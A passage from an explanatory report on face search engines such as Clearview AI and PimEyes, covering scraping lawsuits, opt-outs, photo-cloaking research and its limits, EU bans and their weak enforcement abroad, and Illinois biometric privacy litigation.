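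hiQ then lost on other grounds. In October 2022 the trial judge, Edward Chen, found that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibits scraping and fake accounts, and that LinkedIn could enforce it. hiQ's former lawyers, in Farella Braun + Martel's *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say*, stress that he held hiQ liable only for hiring contractors who created fake accounts. They had an interest in reading the ruling narrowly, but the settlement that followed decided no wider question either.

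That settlement is the most complete victory for a platform in any of these cases. In hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022), hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent ban on automated copying from LinkedIn, whether logged in or not. It also agreed to destroy its LinkedIn data and the software built to collect or analyse them. The material to be destroyed includes dozens of named databases, one of them called "profile_pics", along with cloud backups and copies on local computers. A court order can therefore require a scraper to delete data it already holds, but this one bound only hiQ and the people working with it.

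Judge Chen ruled the other way in January 2024, in Meta's case against Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data. Bright Data had copied only what Facebook and Instagram show to visitors without an account. According to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data*, he found that this did not breach Meta's terms, either while Bright Data had accounts of its own or after it closed them. Meta had once been a Bright Data customer, according to *Game On! Bright Data Scores Major Victory in Web-Scraping Dispute with Meta* on Eric Goldman's blog. A scraper that stays logged out has a good defence against claims under the hacking law and for breach of contract, at least where the terms resemble Meta's.

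X Corp., the owner of Twitter, also lost at first against Bright Data. In May 2024 another California judge, William Alsup, held that federal copyright law displaced X's contract and tort claims against scraping, according to Davis Polk's *Recent District Court decision casts doubt on terms of use*. He later let X try again with a narrower claim, that scrapers were overloading its servers and had forced it to spend millions of dollars on extra capacity (MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules*). *X Nears Deal In Contract, Antitrust Fight With Data Scraper* (Eslinger 2025) reported a settlement in principle in June 2025, so the court never ruled on that claim. It would be hard to use against a company that collects faces slowly across many sites, since the 5 million photos a day estimated above for PimEyes come to only about 58 a second over the whole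 web.

The newest cases rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing a technical barrier that controls access to a copyrighted work. The central dispute is what counts as a barrier. In December 2025, a New York judge ruled that ignoring robots.txt, a file listing pages that a site asks automated programs not to visit, does not count as bypassing a barrier (*Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, Barry Sookman's blog).

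Google tried a stronger barrier, a bot-blocking system called SearchGuard, against SerpApi, a company that copies Google's search results and resells them. SearchGuard sets tests meant to distinguish browsers used by people from automated programs. On 20 July 2026 a California judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*, she permanently dismissed the claims about results that contain no copyrighted material. Google may rewrite the claims about results that do, but The Next Web's *Google scraped the web to build itself* points out that Google might then have to admit how much unlicensed content it displays.

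Reddit did better soon afterwards against SerpApi and the AI company Perplexity, over the same barrier, SearchGuard. The court let most of Reddit's DMCA claims go ahead, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The defendants argued that a barrier cannot control access if any human visitor can read the page. The court disagreed, likening SearchGuard to a door that opens for residents but not for other people. It also held that a company can sue without owning the copyright in every post, and that undermining users' ability to delete what they had written counted as a harm. The judge decided only that Reddit's allegations were plausible, so Reddit still has to prove them.

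A platform full of photographs might have a better case than Reddit, because a photograph is usually original enough for copyright, while the Reddit court had to consider whether a few lines of text are. If other courts follow the ruling, a platform could keep its photos visible to human visitors and still sue a scraper that got past its bot detection. But the barrier would have to be in place at the time of scraping, and the surviving DMCA claim covers getting past the barrier, not what the scraper does with the content afterwards. Photos already scraped would stay in the gallery unless the platform won an order like LinkedIn's.

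A platform that wants a stronger legal position today can put its photos behind a login, where the hacking law clearly applies, but it then loses visitors and often its place in search results. Platforms are also protecting their own business in these cases. Reddit sells its content to AI companies, and X was paying for servers. Nobody pictured is a party to any of the cases. European Union law bans building face databases by untargeted scraping, whether or not the platforms object.

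### What PimEyes leaves out

PimEyes says that it takes its pictures only from the open web and does not search social media. If so, the largest public face search engine already works without pictures from the platforms that wrote to Clearview.

Wenger and colleagues contradict PimEyes, writing that it and Clearview each scraped more than 3 billion images from social media. But their evidence is the New York Times article on Clearview, and PimEyes itself did not claim a figure close to that until about 2023. The statement probably describes Clearview alone, so it is weak evidence against PimEyes.

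PimEyes may exclude social media because of pressure from the platforms. They had threatened Clearview just as PimEyes was becoming widely known, and a company with a dozen employees could hardly afford a lawsuit against Google. But the reason could also be cost, since login walls and bot detection make social networks expensive to copy, or public relations, since the exclusion lets PimEyes present itself as less intrusive than Clearview. Pressure alone does not force every provider to do the same, since FaceCheck.ID advertises searches of social media and stays in business.

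Whatever the reason, the exclusion matters most for private people. The politicians and journalists whom PimEyes found easily in tests have photos all over the web, but someone whose only pictures are on Instagram may not turn up at all. But once a search produces a name, for instance from a club newsletter, the user can look up the person's social profiles by hand.

### Asking to be removed

PimEyes offers a free opt-out. Applicants submit a photo of their face and a copy of an identity document with the other details covered, which gives the company a good picture and proof of whose it is. Clearview accepts deletion requests from residents of some US states whose privacy laws require it, and also asks for a photo.

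Removal from PimEyes does not reliably last. In 2022 the New York Times searched for a woman about a month after PimEyes had accepted her opt-out, and explicit pictures of her still came up. Gobronidze told the newspaper that an opt-out hides pictures that closely resemble the submitted photo when the request is made. People who want to stay hidden therefore have to repeat the request with several different photos.

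If a face search engine only deletes a person's existing entries, its crawler will add the same pictures again on its next visit, because the source pages are still online. To keep them out, the provider has to store the person's face embedding permanently and compare every new picture with it. Even then, a picture taken in profile or twenty years ago may score too low for the filter to catch, yet still match a photo that someone uploads to search. The person also has to find every search engine and ask each one separately to remove their pictures.

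Taking the picture off the original website works better, since it keeps every provider from collecting it there in later crawls. But the person in the picture often doesn't control the website.

### Cloaking: changing the picture before posting it

Researchers have built tools for people who want to post photos that humans can recognise and software cannot. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, call the method cloaking. The software makes small changes to a photo's pixels so that its embedding moves away from the person's real face and towards someone else's. If x is the photo, δ the change, E the network that computes embeddings and t a photo of a very different person, Fawkes looks for the δ that minimises

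d(E(x + δ), E(t)), subject to |δ| < ρ

where d is again the distance between embeddings and ρ limits how visible the change may be. A tracker who scrapes cloaked photos ends up with a gallery entry in the wrong place. When someone later photographs the person in the street, the new picture lands near the person's true position and finds nothing there.

Shan and colleagues reported that cloaking gave at least 95% protection, and 100% against recognition services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++. When half of the tracker's pictures were uncloaked, adding a decoy identity helped keep protection above 80%.

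These results did not hold up in a larger test. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) note in *LowKey* that the Fawkes team had tested the commercial services with a gallery of only 50 pictures. The Fawkes design also assumed that a tracker trains a model on each person's photos, whereas large systems compare embeddings from a fixed network. Their own tool, LowKey, pushes a photo's embedding as far as possible from the original, without aiming for a target person. It does this in four networks at once, both with and without blurring, and with a penalty for visible damage. They protected the photos of 100 people in a large public collection and then searched for those people with unprotected pictures.

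Later tools tried to make cloaking practical. Chow, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition*, found that earlier methods could take over 100 seconds per photo, even on a powerful server, and built Chameleon, which computes one reusable mask for each user. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Protego*, found that such masks pull all of a user's protected photos towards the same wrong place, so a search that starts from one protected photo finds the others. Without a remedy, searches found 79% of protected photos, compared with 72% of unprotected ones. Protego therefore trains its mask to scatter a user's photos as well as move them away from the real face. It stores the mask as a flat map of the face and bends it to fit each pose, which takes 93 milliseconds per picture on a fast graphics card.

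For Fawkes and LowKey, the percentages below are the share of searches that succeeded. For Protego, they are recall. If a person has 50 pictures in the gallery, recall is the share of those 50 that appear in the top 50 results.

| Tool | Test | No protection | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes | Amazon, right person ranked first | 93.7% | 77.5% |
| LowKey | Amazon, right person ranked first | 93.7% | 0.6% |
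| LowKey | Amazon, right person in top 50 | 95.4% | 2.4% |
| Fawkes | Microsoft | 90.5% | 74.2% |
| LowKey | Microsoft | 90.5% | 0.1% |
| Protego | Public model, only gallery or only query photos protected | 71.7% | 1.1% or less |
| Protego | Public model, gallery and query photos protected | 71.7% | 18.1% |
| Protego | MagFace, gallery and query photos protected | 98% | 34% |

Cherepanova and colleagues ran the first five tests and Wang and colleagues ran the rest, so each team tested its own tool. Neither tested a working face search engine, where the gallery is far larger. A larger gallery would help the tool's user somewhat, because more strangers' pictures could rank above theirs. But someone searching for a name needs only one good match. One of the actors in the Protego test had 92 pictures in the gallery, and recall of 18% would still return about 17 of them.

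### Why the person posting has to commit first

The evidence against cloaking as a whole comes from Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, who tested Fawkes and LowKey against models that the tools' designers had not planned for. They describe cloaking as a game in which the user moves first. Once a scraper has copied a cloaked photo, the user cannot change that copy, but the tracker can use any model, including one developed later. The user therefore stays hidden only if the cloak defeats every model developed for as long as the face remains recognisable.

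Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 30% chance that a new model can recognize faces despite a given cloak. The chance that the cloak still works after ten years is then 0.7^10, or about 3%.

Real cloaks failed faster than that. The first version of Fawkes came out in July 2020 and had 500,000 downloads by the following April, but it worked only against the one model it had targeted. The developers released a stronger version in April 2021. It raised the error rate of its new target to 100%, but did not work against MagFace, a model published the month before. LowKey defeated MagFace, but failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general-purpose image model, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces.

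Updating the cloak did not protect users either. When half of a person's photos had the old Fawkes cloak and half the new one, the model that the new version was supposed to fool got only 6% of searches wrong, because the old photos were enough to identify the person. In another test, a single uncloaked photo among cloaked ones greatly weakened the protection.

A tracker does not have to wait for better models to defeat cloaks. Cloaking tools are public, so anyone can run a collection of celebrity photos through one and train a network to give the cloaked and uncloaked versions similar embeddings. Before this training, cloaks raised a model's error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. Afterwards, users of the tools were no harder to identify than anyone else. Another network learned to detect cloaked photos with 99.8% accuracy, so a tracker could also discard those photos and use the rest.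 A model that resists cloaks may be slightly less accurate on ordinary photos, but a search engine can reserve it for searches where its best model finds no confident match.

These experiments used tidy celebrity photos and protected one user at a time, which may have made the tracker's job easier. They also predate Protego. Wang and colleagues accept that training on protected photos might weaken Protego, but consider it impractical because someone would have to label the photos by hand. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided that work by starting from celebrity photos that already had labels, and a tracker could try the same against Protego because its code is public. Protego's masks differ for each user, which might make them harder to train against, but that would not protect users from better models. Protego already fails to protect a third of a person's pictures against MagFace, a model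 from 2021.

Wearing a disguise, such as specially patterned glasses, lets a person act after the operator has chosen a model, rather than before, and change the pattern if it stops working. But the person has to know which model is in use and wear the disguise whenever a stranger might take a picture.

Cloaking can also do harm. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that cautious people who would otherwise stay offline will post photos because they trust the tool. They argue that even a perfect cloak would come too late for most other adults, because a tracker can ignore everything posted since the first cloaking tools appeared and match new photos against older, unprotected ones.

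## Bans and the problem of reaching companies abroad

Two European Union laws restrict who may build a gallery of faces: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. Regulators in seven European countries have found that Clearview AI or PimEyes broke data protection law. Both companies still have billions of pictures and sell searches.

To work against a company abroad, a ban must cover what the company does, and an authority must have the power to enforce it and be willing to use that power. The company must also have something within the authority's reach that it would mind losing, such as money, customers, servers or its directors' freedom to travel. Courts can settle whether a ban applies, and parliaments can appoint an authority to enforce it, but neither can place a foreign company's money or servers within that authority's reach.

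### What the AI Act forbids

Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act bans selling, putting into service or using AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" through "untargeted scraping" of face pictures from the internet or CCTV footage. According to Koever, the European Parliament pushed hardest for this ban. The stated reason was that such databases add to the feeling of mass surveillance and threaten privacy.

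The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines compare untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner that takes in as much as it can without aiming at particular people. Crawling the web for every face, as Clearview and PimEyes do, is therefore untargeted, but collecting pictures of one wanted man is not.

*Für öffentliche Räume ohne automatisierte biometrische Erkennungssysteme* (Vogtschmidt, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), a motion by the Left party in the German parliament, lists several gaps in the ban that the parliament's research service had identified. The ban covers faces but not voices or ways of walking. It does not cover databases that investigators build for a targeted inquiry, or databases built without AI. National security and defence fall outside the AI Act. The exception for databases built without AI seems of little use to a face search engine, which needs a neural network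 to compute its embeddings. But a provider could argue that it scraped the images with an ordinary crawler and used the network only afterwards.

The words "create or expand" may leave a wider gap because, read literally, they do not cover a subscriber who searches an existing gallery. A provider that stopped crawling the day before the ban took effect could keep selling searches of the faces it already had, and a gallery can still identify many adults after a decade.

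The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. PimEyes, which reported a team of 12 in 2025, would probably count as small. If its turnover were €5 million, its maximum fine would be €350,000.

### What data protection law adds

The GDPR can be much harsher on a small company. Its maximum fine for serious breaches is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the same company with a turnover of €5 million could be fined €20 million.

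The GDPR also covers more of what a face search engine does. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and it becomes biometric data when software processes it in a way that can single that person out, such as by computing an embedding. Article 9 forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. The two relevant exceptions are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public".

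Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* explains why the London campaign group thinks neither exception helps Clearview. Nobody in the gallery consented, and the group argues that a face found on the web does not count as biometric data that the person has made public. In many cases, someone else posted the picture. The group also argues that Clearview cannot rely on "legitimate interests", a ground in Article 6 that lets companies use ordinary personal data without consent.

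Storing biometric data counts as processing it, so the GDPR applies to a gallery even after a company stops adding to it. The regulation also gives people the right to see the data a company holds about them and, in many cases, to have it deleted.

The GDPR applies to companies without an office in the EU if they sell goods or services to people there, as PimEyes does, or if they process data in connection with monitoring how people there behave (Article 3(2)(b)). The UK kept the same rule after leaving the EU, and Clifford Chance's *Clearview AI appeals the ICO's monetary penalty notice* (2023) identifies it as the basis for the British case against Clearview.

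A company with an EU office deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main EU office. If a company has no EU office, each national authority has to act on its own, so Privacy International and its allies had to file five separate complaints against Clearview in May 2021, in the UK, France, Italy, Greece and Austria.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Hamburg's data protection authority had already ruled in January 2021 that Clearview's gallery was illegal, but it ordered the company to delete only the biometric profile of the man who had complained, according to EPIC's *Hamburg DPA Deems Clearview AI's Biometric Photo database Illegal* (2021). Most later orders covered everyone in the country concerned.

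| Authority | What it ordered | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, February 2022 | €20 million fine; delete data on people in Italy | No known payment or deletion |
| Greece, July 2022 | €20 million fine; delete the data and stop collecting | Unpaid in September 2024 |
| France, December 2021 to May 2023 | Stop and delete within two months; then a €20 million fine; then €5.2 million more | Unpaid in September 2024 |
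| Austria, May 2023 | Erase one complainant's data and name an EU representative; no fine | No known compliance |
| Netherlands, May 2024 | €30.5 million fine; four orders to stop, with up to €5.1 million in further penalties | Clearview did not contest it and called it unenforceable |
| United Kingdom, May 2022 | £7.55 million fine; delete data on UK residents and stop processing | Still in court in October 2026 |
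| British Columbia, 2021 | Stop offering the service; delete images collected without consent | Clearview lost its appeal in February 2026 |

Clearview's fines in EU countries total €95.7 million. Computable's *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024) reported that the company had not paid the French and Greek fines, and Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* says it has "rejected, ignored or evaded" all its fines. There is no public sign that Clearview has deleted any country's faces from its gallery, which has doubled in size since 2023.

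The French authority tried to make ignoring it more expensive by fining Clearview an extra €5.2 million. Clearview had neither carried out the order to stop and delete nor paid the first fine. According to Privacy International, the extra fine was for not carrying out the order, while AFP's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024) describes it as a penalty for not paying the first fine.

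When France fined Clearview in 2022, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said that the company had no premises or customers there and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. DailyAI's *Clearview AI fined $33m for facial recognition image scraping* (2024) reported that Clearview called the later Dutch fine "unlawful, devoid of due process, and … unenforceable".

The third objection has been right so far. American courts will often enforce a foreign judgment that awards damages to a private person, but they generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. A European regulator can therefore collect only if Clearview brings assets to Europe.

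The Dutch decision shows how little a final ruling achieves without that. Clearview never lodged an objection, so it can no longer appeal, as the Dutch authority pointed out in Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. The authority still has no way to collect the fine.

### What the European bans did change

The bans had more effect on Clearview's potential customers. A European police force has offices, a budget and a supervisor, so it can't ignore the law as Clearview does. In February 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview. Three years later the Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they faced heavy fines for using it. Clearview told the Dutch authority that it served only intelligence and investigation agencies outside the EU.

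If success means that fewer people can use a service, this is a partial success. It's unclear how large the market would otherwise have been, because Clearview was still a young company when the first regulators acted. This outcome also doesn't protect the Europeans in the gallery, whose photos police forces on other continents can still search.

The Canadian case was similar. The privacy commissioners of British Columbia, Alberta, Québec and the federal government investigated Clearview after it began marketing its service to Canadian clients in 2020. The company left the Canadian market during the investigation, before any final order. This was the clearest change in its behaviour in any of these cases.

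The order from British Columbia's commissioner followed in 2021. Clearview challenged it in court, arguing that a provincial law should not apply outside the province, and lost twice. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that the appeal judges thought Clearview's argument would make any company that collects personal information through a global search engine immune from domestic privacy laws. Their ruling established that the order is valid, but it did not settle whether Clearview can be made to carry it out in the United States.

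### The British case

Clearview has fought the British case much harder than the larger fines in continental Europe. The UK's Information Commissioner fined it £7,552,800 in May 2022, after first proposing just over £17 million, and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal overturned the fine and the order in October 2023. It accepted that Clearview's service was related to monitoring people's behaviour, but held that UK data protection law did not apply because the customers were foreign police and security agencies.

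In October 2025 a higher court, the Upper Tribunal, reversed the decision. Clearview had argued that its work was so bound up with that of its government clients that the two had merged. The judges found the relationship no closer than any other between parties who exchange electronic data. They also rejected the argument that passive collection by machines is not monitoring because nobody is watching. In their view, a company is monitoring if it gathers data in case somebody wants to look at it later and keeps it available for that purpose.

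Privacy International, which took part in the case, had also warned that nobody would be responsible for the data if the law exempted a company because it serves a state, and exempted the state because it relies on a company. The tribunal did not rule on this, because it had already found too little connection between Clearview and its clients for the exemption to apply.

Faegre Drinker's *Decision of the UK Information Commissioner's Office Tribunal on Clearview AI* (2025) explains that the judges sent the case back to a new lower tribunal to consider whether the fine and the order were justified. Before that could happen, Clearview won permission to appeal in December 2025, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

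The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the questions before the court, drawing mostly on Privacy International's written argument. If the judges decide that Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, the company loses. If they decide that only its customers do, it still needs them to find either that its processing does not "relate to" that monitoring or that work for foreign states is exempt.

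Even if it loses, more than four years after the fine, a tribunal would still have to decide whether the fine was justified.

*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview's lawyers told the court a deletion order could end its business. The company has ignored similar orders elsewhere. Complying with one would be hard, partly because a photograph rarely shows where its subject lives. To remove everybody who lives in the UK, Clearview would have to guess from web addresses and other clues, and would either miss many UK residents or delete many other people's photographs. If several countries enforced such orders, the gallery could shrink drastically.

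But this does not explain why Clearview hired barristers in London but did not object to the Dutch fine. Privacy International suspects that the company prefers to contest jurisdiction because it lost its most important battle over the substance, in Illinois. (That case ended in a settlement, which a US appeals court has since thrown out, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.) Clearview may also hope to sell to British and Canadian police one day, or fear that American judges would take a British or Canadian court ruling more seriously than a regulator's decision. If so, it has more to lose in those countries than its balance sheet suggests.

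### PimEyes and its changing addresses

PimEyes is in a different position because it sells to the public in Europe. The longest case against it began on 31 July 2020, when Matthias Marx, a spokesman for the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, complained to the Hamburg data protection authority (kantorkel, 2026, *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*). PimEyes had not answered his request to see and delete his data.

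The first obstacle was deciding which country should handle the complaint. PimEyes had started in Poland, and the Polish authority would take the lead if the company still had an office there. The Austrian privacy group noyb joined the case in May 2021, and its log shows that the Polish authority did not have the file that July. In August 2022 Hamburg's authority told noyb by telephone that it could not enforce a decision against PimEyes, and that Poland was not responsible either unless somebody proved that the company had an office there. noyb sent information from the Polish company register in October 2023.

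A year later the Hamburg authority said it would look for new ways forward and asked for documents from 2020, according to PPC Land's *noyb sues Hamburg DPA as PimEyes keeps scanning faces unhindered*. It closed the case on 7 November 2025. It considered PimEyes unlawful and found that the company should have answered Marx, but it issued only an "information letter", saying that PimEyes was based in Dubai and did not reply to enquiries.

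In those five years PimEyes had also given addresses in Poland, the Seychelles and Belize. The authority apparently never checked whether any of them was real, according to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*. PimEyes is subject to the GDPR wherever it is registered, because it sells to people in Germany. But each new address reopened the questions of who should act and where to send the letters, while PimEyes's gallery kept growing.

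With noyb's support, Marx sued the Hamburg authority on 30 April 2026. If he wins, the authority will have to reconsider his complaint and probably take some effective measure. The court would not itself order PimEyes to do anything.

The Hamburg authority's position is understandable. Other regulators fined Clearview nearly €100 million and, as far as anyone knows, collected none of it. A small authority might reasonably prefer to spend its time on companies that respond to it. Orders that everyone expects a company to ignore could also make the authority look powerless.

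But a formal order can be useful even if the company ignores it. The Dutch decision gave Dutch organisations a reason not to buy from Clearview. When noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria, it could cite the findings of several regulators. Felix Mikolasch, noyb's lawyer, also argued that an authority can't know a measure will fail before trying it. The law doesn't exempt companies that move often enough, but other authorities would in effect create that exemption if they followed Hamburg's example.

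### An AI Act ban without an enforcer

The AI Act might have offered another way to act against PimEyes, but for a long time nobody in Germany could enforce it. The Act's ban on untargeted scraping took effect on 2 February 2025. EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name the responsible authorities, and Germany was almost a year late. Its law came into force on 29 July 2026 and gave most of the work to the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) said it would receive complaints and monitor banned practices in the areas under its responsibility.

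For the first 18 months, then, Germany had no agency to enforce the ban. In October 2026 Koever asked the Bundesnetzagentur what it was doing about PimEyes. The agency had received one complaint about the service and would not comment on current or planned proceedings. It can open an investigation without a complaint and demand information and documents from PimEyes to establish whether the ban covers the service. The company would presumably argue that it doesn't, since its director denies that the service uses biometric matching.

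The agency had held its powers for less than three months, so its silence is little indication of what it will do. The delay before it received them is harder to excuse, because the text of the ban had been public since 2024.

The German government also has reasons not to press the issue. In 2026 the cabinet proposed letting federal police and the migration office compare faces with publicly accessible pictures online. Civil society groups warned that this could lead authorities to hire companies such as Clearview or PimEyes, according to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*. Lewandowski's finding that such comparisons require a database makes the proposal hard to reconcile with the ban. Because the government wants an exception for its own police, it may not want its regulator to interpret the ban broadly.

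The EU has meanwhile added tools that make fake nude images to its list of banned practices. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, asks who will enforce it.

### The means regulators have not used

noyb's answer to the Hamburg authority is that it gave up before trying the measures most likely to work. It proposes three: freezing PimEyes's funds in Europe, ordering its service providers to delete data, and acting against its director personally. All of them depend on a formal decision, and an information letter is no basis for any of them.

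**Freezing funds** should work better against PimEyes than against Clearview, because PimEyes has European customers. Suppose 10,000 of them pay the German price of €32.90 a month, or €329,000 in total. That money has to pass through a bank or payment company, often one in the EU. If that company pays PimEyes every week, a freeze would catch about €76,000 at a time. That is far less than a large fine, but keeping the freeze in place would stop the income. The authority would have to find the account first, and PimEyes could switch to a payment company elsewhere.

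**Ordering service providers to act** is the only one of these measures that could remove faces from a gallery without the owner's cooperation. The GDPR lets authorities give orders to hosting companies and other businesses that process data on somebody else's behalf. If PimEyes rents servers in the EU, an authority could order the hosting company to delete the data on them.

The weakness of deletion is that a gallery is easy to copy. If PimEyes stored 3.5 billion embeddings of 512 numbers each, at four bytes per number, they would take up about 7.2 terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Any provider that expects trouble will keep a copy outside Europe and could be back online within days. It would still lose time and money, and it might lose new pictures it had not backed up.

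Under EU market surveillance rules, which the AI Act adopts, authorities can also require internet companies to restrict access to a website if nothing else will end a serious risk. Germans could get around such a restriction on PimEyes with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, but casual users might not bother.

Regulators have discussed pursuing directors more than any other measure. In September 2024, Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch authority, announced that it would examine whether it could fine Clearview's managers. Wolfsen said in Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M* that directors are liable if they know their company is breaking the GDPR, can stop it and choose not to. Clearview's directors seem to meet these conditions, since the company has received half a dozen adverse decisions. Yet the Dutch authority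 does not appear to have fined anyone personally in the two years since the announcement.

noyb went further in October 2025 and filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Some headlines called this "criminal charges", but it was a request to the public prosecutor, who decides whether to bring any. Austrian law allows prison sentences for some data protection offences, and Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported that the company's executives could face jail. Extradition from the United States is unlikely, because it normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. The more realistic threat is arrest on a visit to Europe, as noyb points out in PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*.

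How much personal liability matters depends on the person. An executive who sells only to American police can do without travelling to Italy. PimEyes's director is Georgian, and a ban on travelling to or banking in the EU might matter much more to someone living near it. Executives also remain personally liable when their company moves, which removes most of the benefit of registering in Belize.

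So the case for these measures is much stronger against PimEyes than against Clearview. No regulator appears to have used any of them against a face search engine, so there is no direct evidence that they would work. Success against PimEyes would also leave rivals such as ProFaceFinder, TrustPics and FaceCheck.ID, which the Left party's motion also names. But a ruling that a hosting company must delete an unlawful gallery, or that a director is personally liable for one, would apply to these rivals too, and the next regulator would not need five years to work out whether it could act.

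## Liability: what lawsuits and settlements changed

In the United States, people whose faces are in a company's gallery can sometimes sue the company without waiting for a regulator to act. Liability, the legal duty to pay for a harm or for breaking a rule, can compensate the people affected. It can also deter a company from conduct when the company expects a lawsuit to cost more than the conduct earns.

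Liability can compensate victims and deter harm, but it can do one without the other. A rich company may pay its victims and carry on as before, and a cautious one may drop a product because it fears a lawsuit, even if nobody ever sues.

Deterrence depends on how much a company stands to lose. Let p be the chance that it loses in court, D the damages, and A the assets that the court can reach. Its expected loss is

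p × min(D, A)

and it has a financial reason to comply if this is more than compliance would cost. The smaller of D and A counts because nobody can collect more than the company has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it has almost nothing to collect.

### Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act

Most American lawsuits over face recognition rely on Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which applies to private companies and individuals but not to government agencies. According to the 2025 ruling that approved Clearview AI's class settlement (*In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois), a company needs a person's written consent before it collects their biometric data. It may not sell the data or otherwise profit from them, and it may disclose them only with consent or in a few other cases,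 such as under a warrant.

Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Someone who can prove a larger loss can claim that instead. The court can also award legal fees and order the company to stop.

The fixed sums matter because hardly anyone could prove how much a stored embedding had harmed them. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* that people can sue over a violation of the law without proving that the violation caused further harm. The ruling helped the plaintiffs in one of the Clearview cases, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric privacy suit against Clearview AI remanded to state court*. Lawyers can then combine many small claims into a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

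In 2023 the same court ruled that each scan is a separate violation. If an employer used face scans to clock 1,000 workers in and out, and scanned each worker 1,000 times a year, one year's damages at $1,000 per scan would come to $1 billion. In August 2024 the legislature changed the law so that repeated collection from the same person by the same method counts as a single violation, which cuts the damages in this example to $1 million. A federal appeals court has since applied the change to older cases, and Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlements to shrink.

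The amendment helps a face search engine much less, because its potential liability depends on the number of people in its gallery. If the gallery includes 5 million Illinois residents, the damages still start at $5 billion.

Large consumer companies have the same problem. Amazon faces a class of more than 100,000 people over a tool for trying on products virtually, and Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class* (2025) warns corporate lawyers that larger companies tend to face larger classes. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that Apple failed to stop a class action worth up to $32.5 billion. At $5,000 each, that would cover 6.5 million people.

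### Facebook and the Texas settlements

Facebook's case showed how expensive BIPA could be. The company had been computing embeddings from its members' photos to suggest whom to tag, and Illinois users sued in 2015. The class included about 7 million people, so the possible damages ran from $7 billion to $35 billion. Facebook offered $550 million in January 2020, then raised its offer to $650 million after the judge doubted that the first was enough. The judge approved the settlement in February 2021. About 1.6 million people filed claims, and most received roughly $400.

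Facebook's settlement is the best result on record for compensation over face data. The sum was small for Facebook, which made $29 billion in profit in 2020, or about that much every eight days.

Under the settlement, Facebook also agreed to turn face recognition off for users who had not opted in, and to delete class members' stored embeddings unless they consented to Facebook keeping them. In November 2021 it shut the system down worldwide and said it would delete the embeddings of more than a billion people.

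The lawsuits' role in the shutdown is uncertain. BIPA didn't require it, because the law allows face recognition with consent, and more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in. Facebook attributed the shutdown to public concern about the technology and a lack of clear rules. The company was also in the middle of a scandal over documents leaked by a former employee, Frances Haugen, and may have wanted some good news.

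But consent from users did not remove the legal risk. To find the people who had opted in, the software had to analyse every face in a photo, including faces of people who had never joined Facebook. One of them, Clayton Zellmer, had sued, and his case was still open when Facebook shut the system down. Facebook won it in 2024. Tagging suggestions brought in little money directly, so even a modest chance of another settlement was a good reason to drop them. The lawsuits probably contributed a lot to the decision, but nobody outside the company can say whether Facebook would have kept the feature without them.

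The next decision by Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, is easier to trace to the law. In October 2024 Meta announced that it would use face recognition again, to catch advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces. It left Illinois, Texas, the European Union, Britain and South Korea out of the first trial because it did not have regulatory clearance there.

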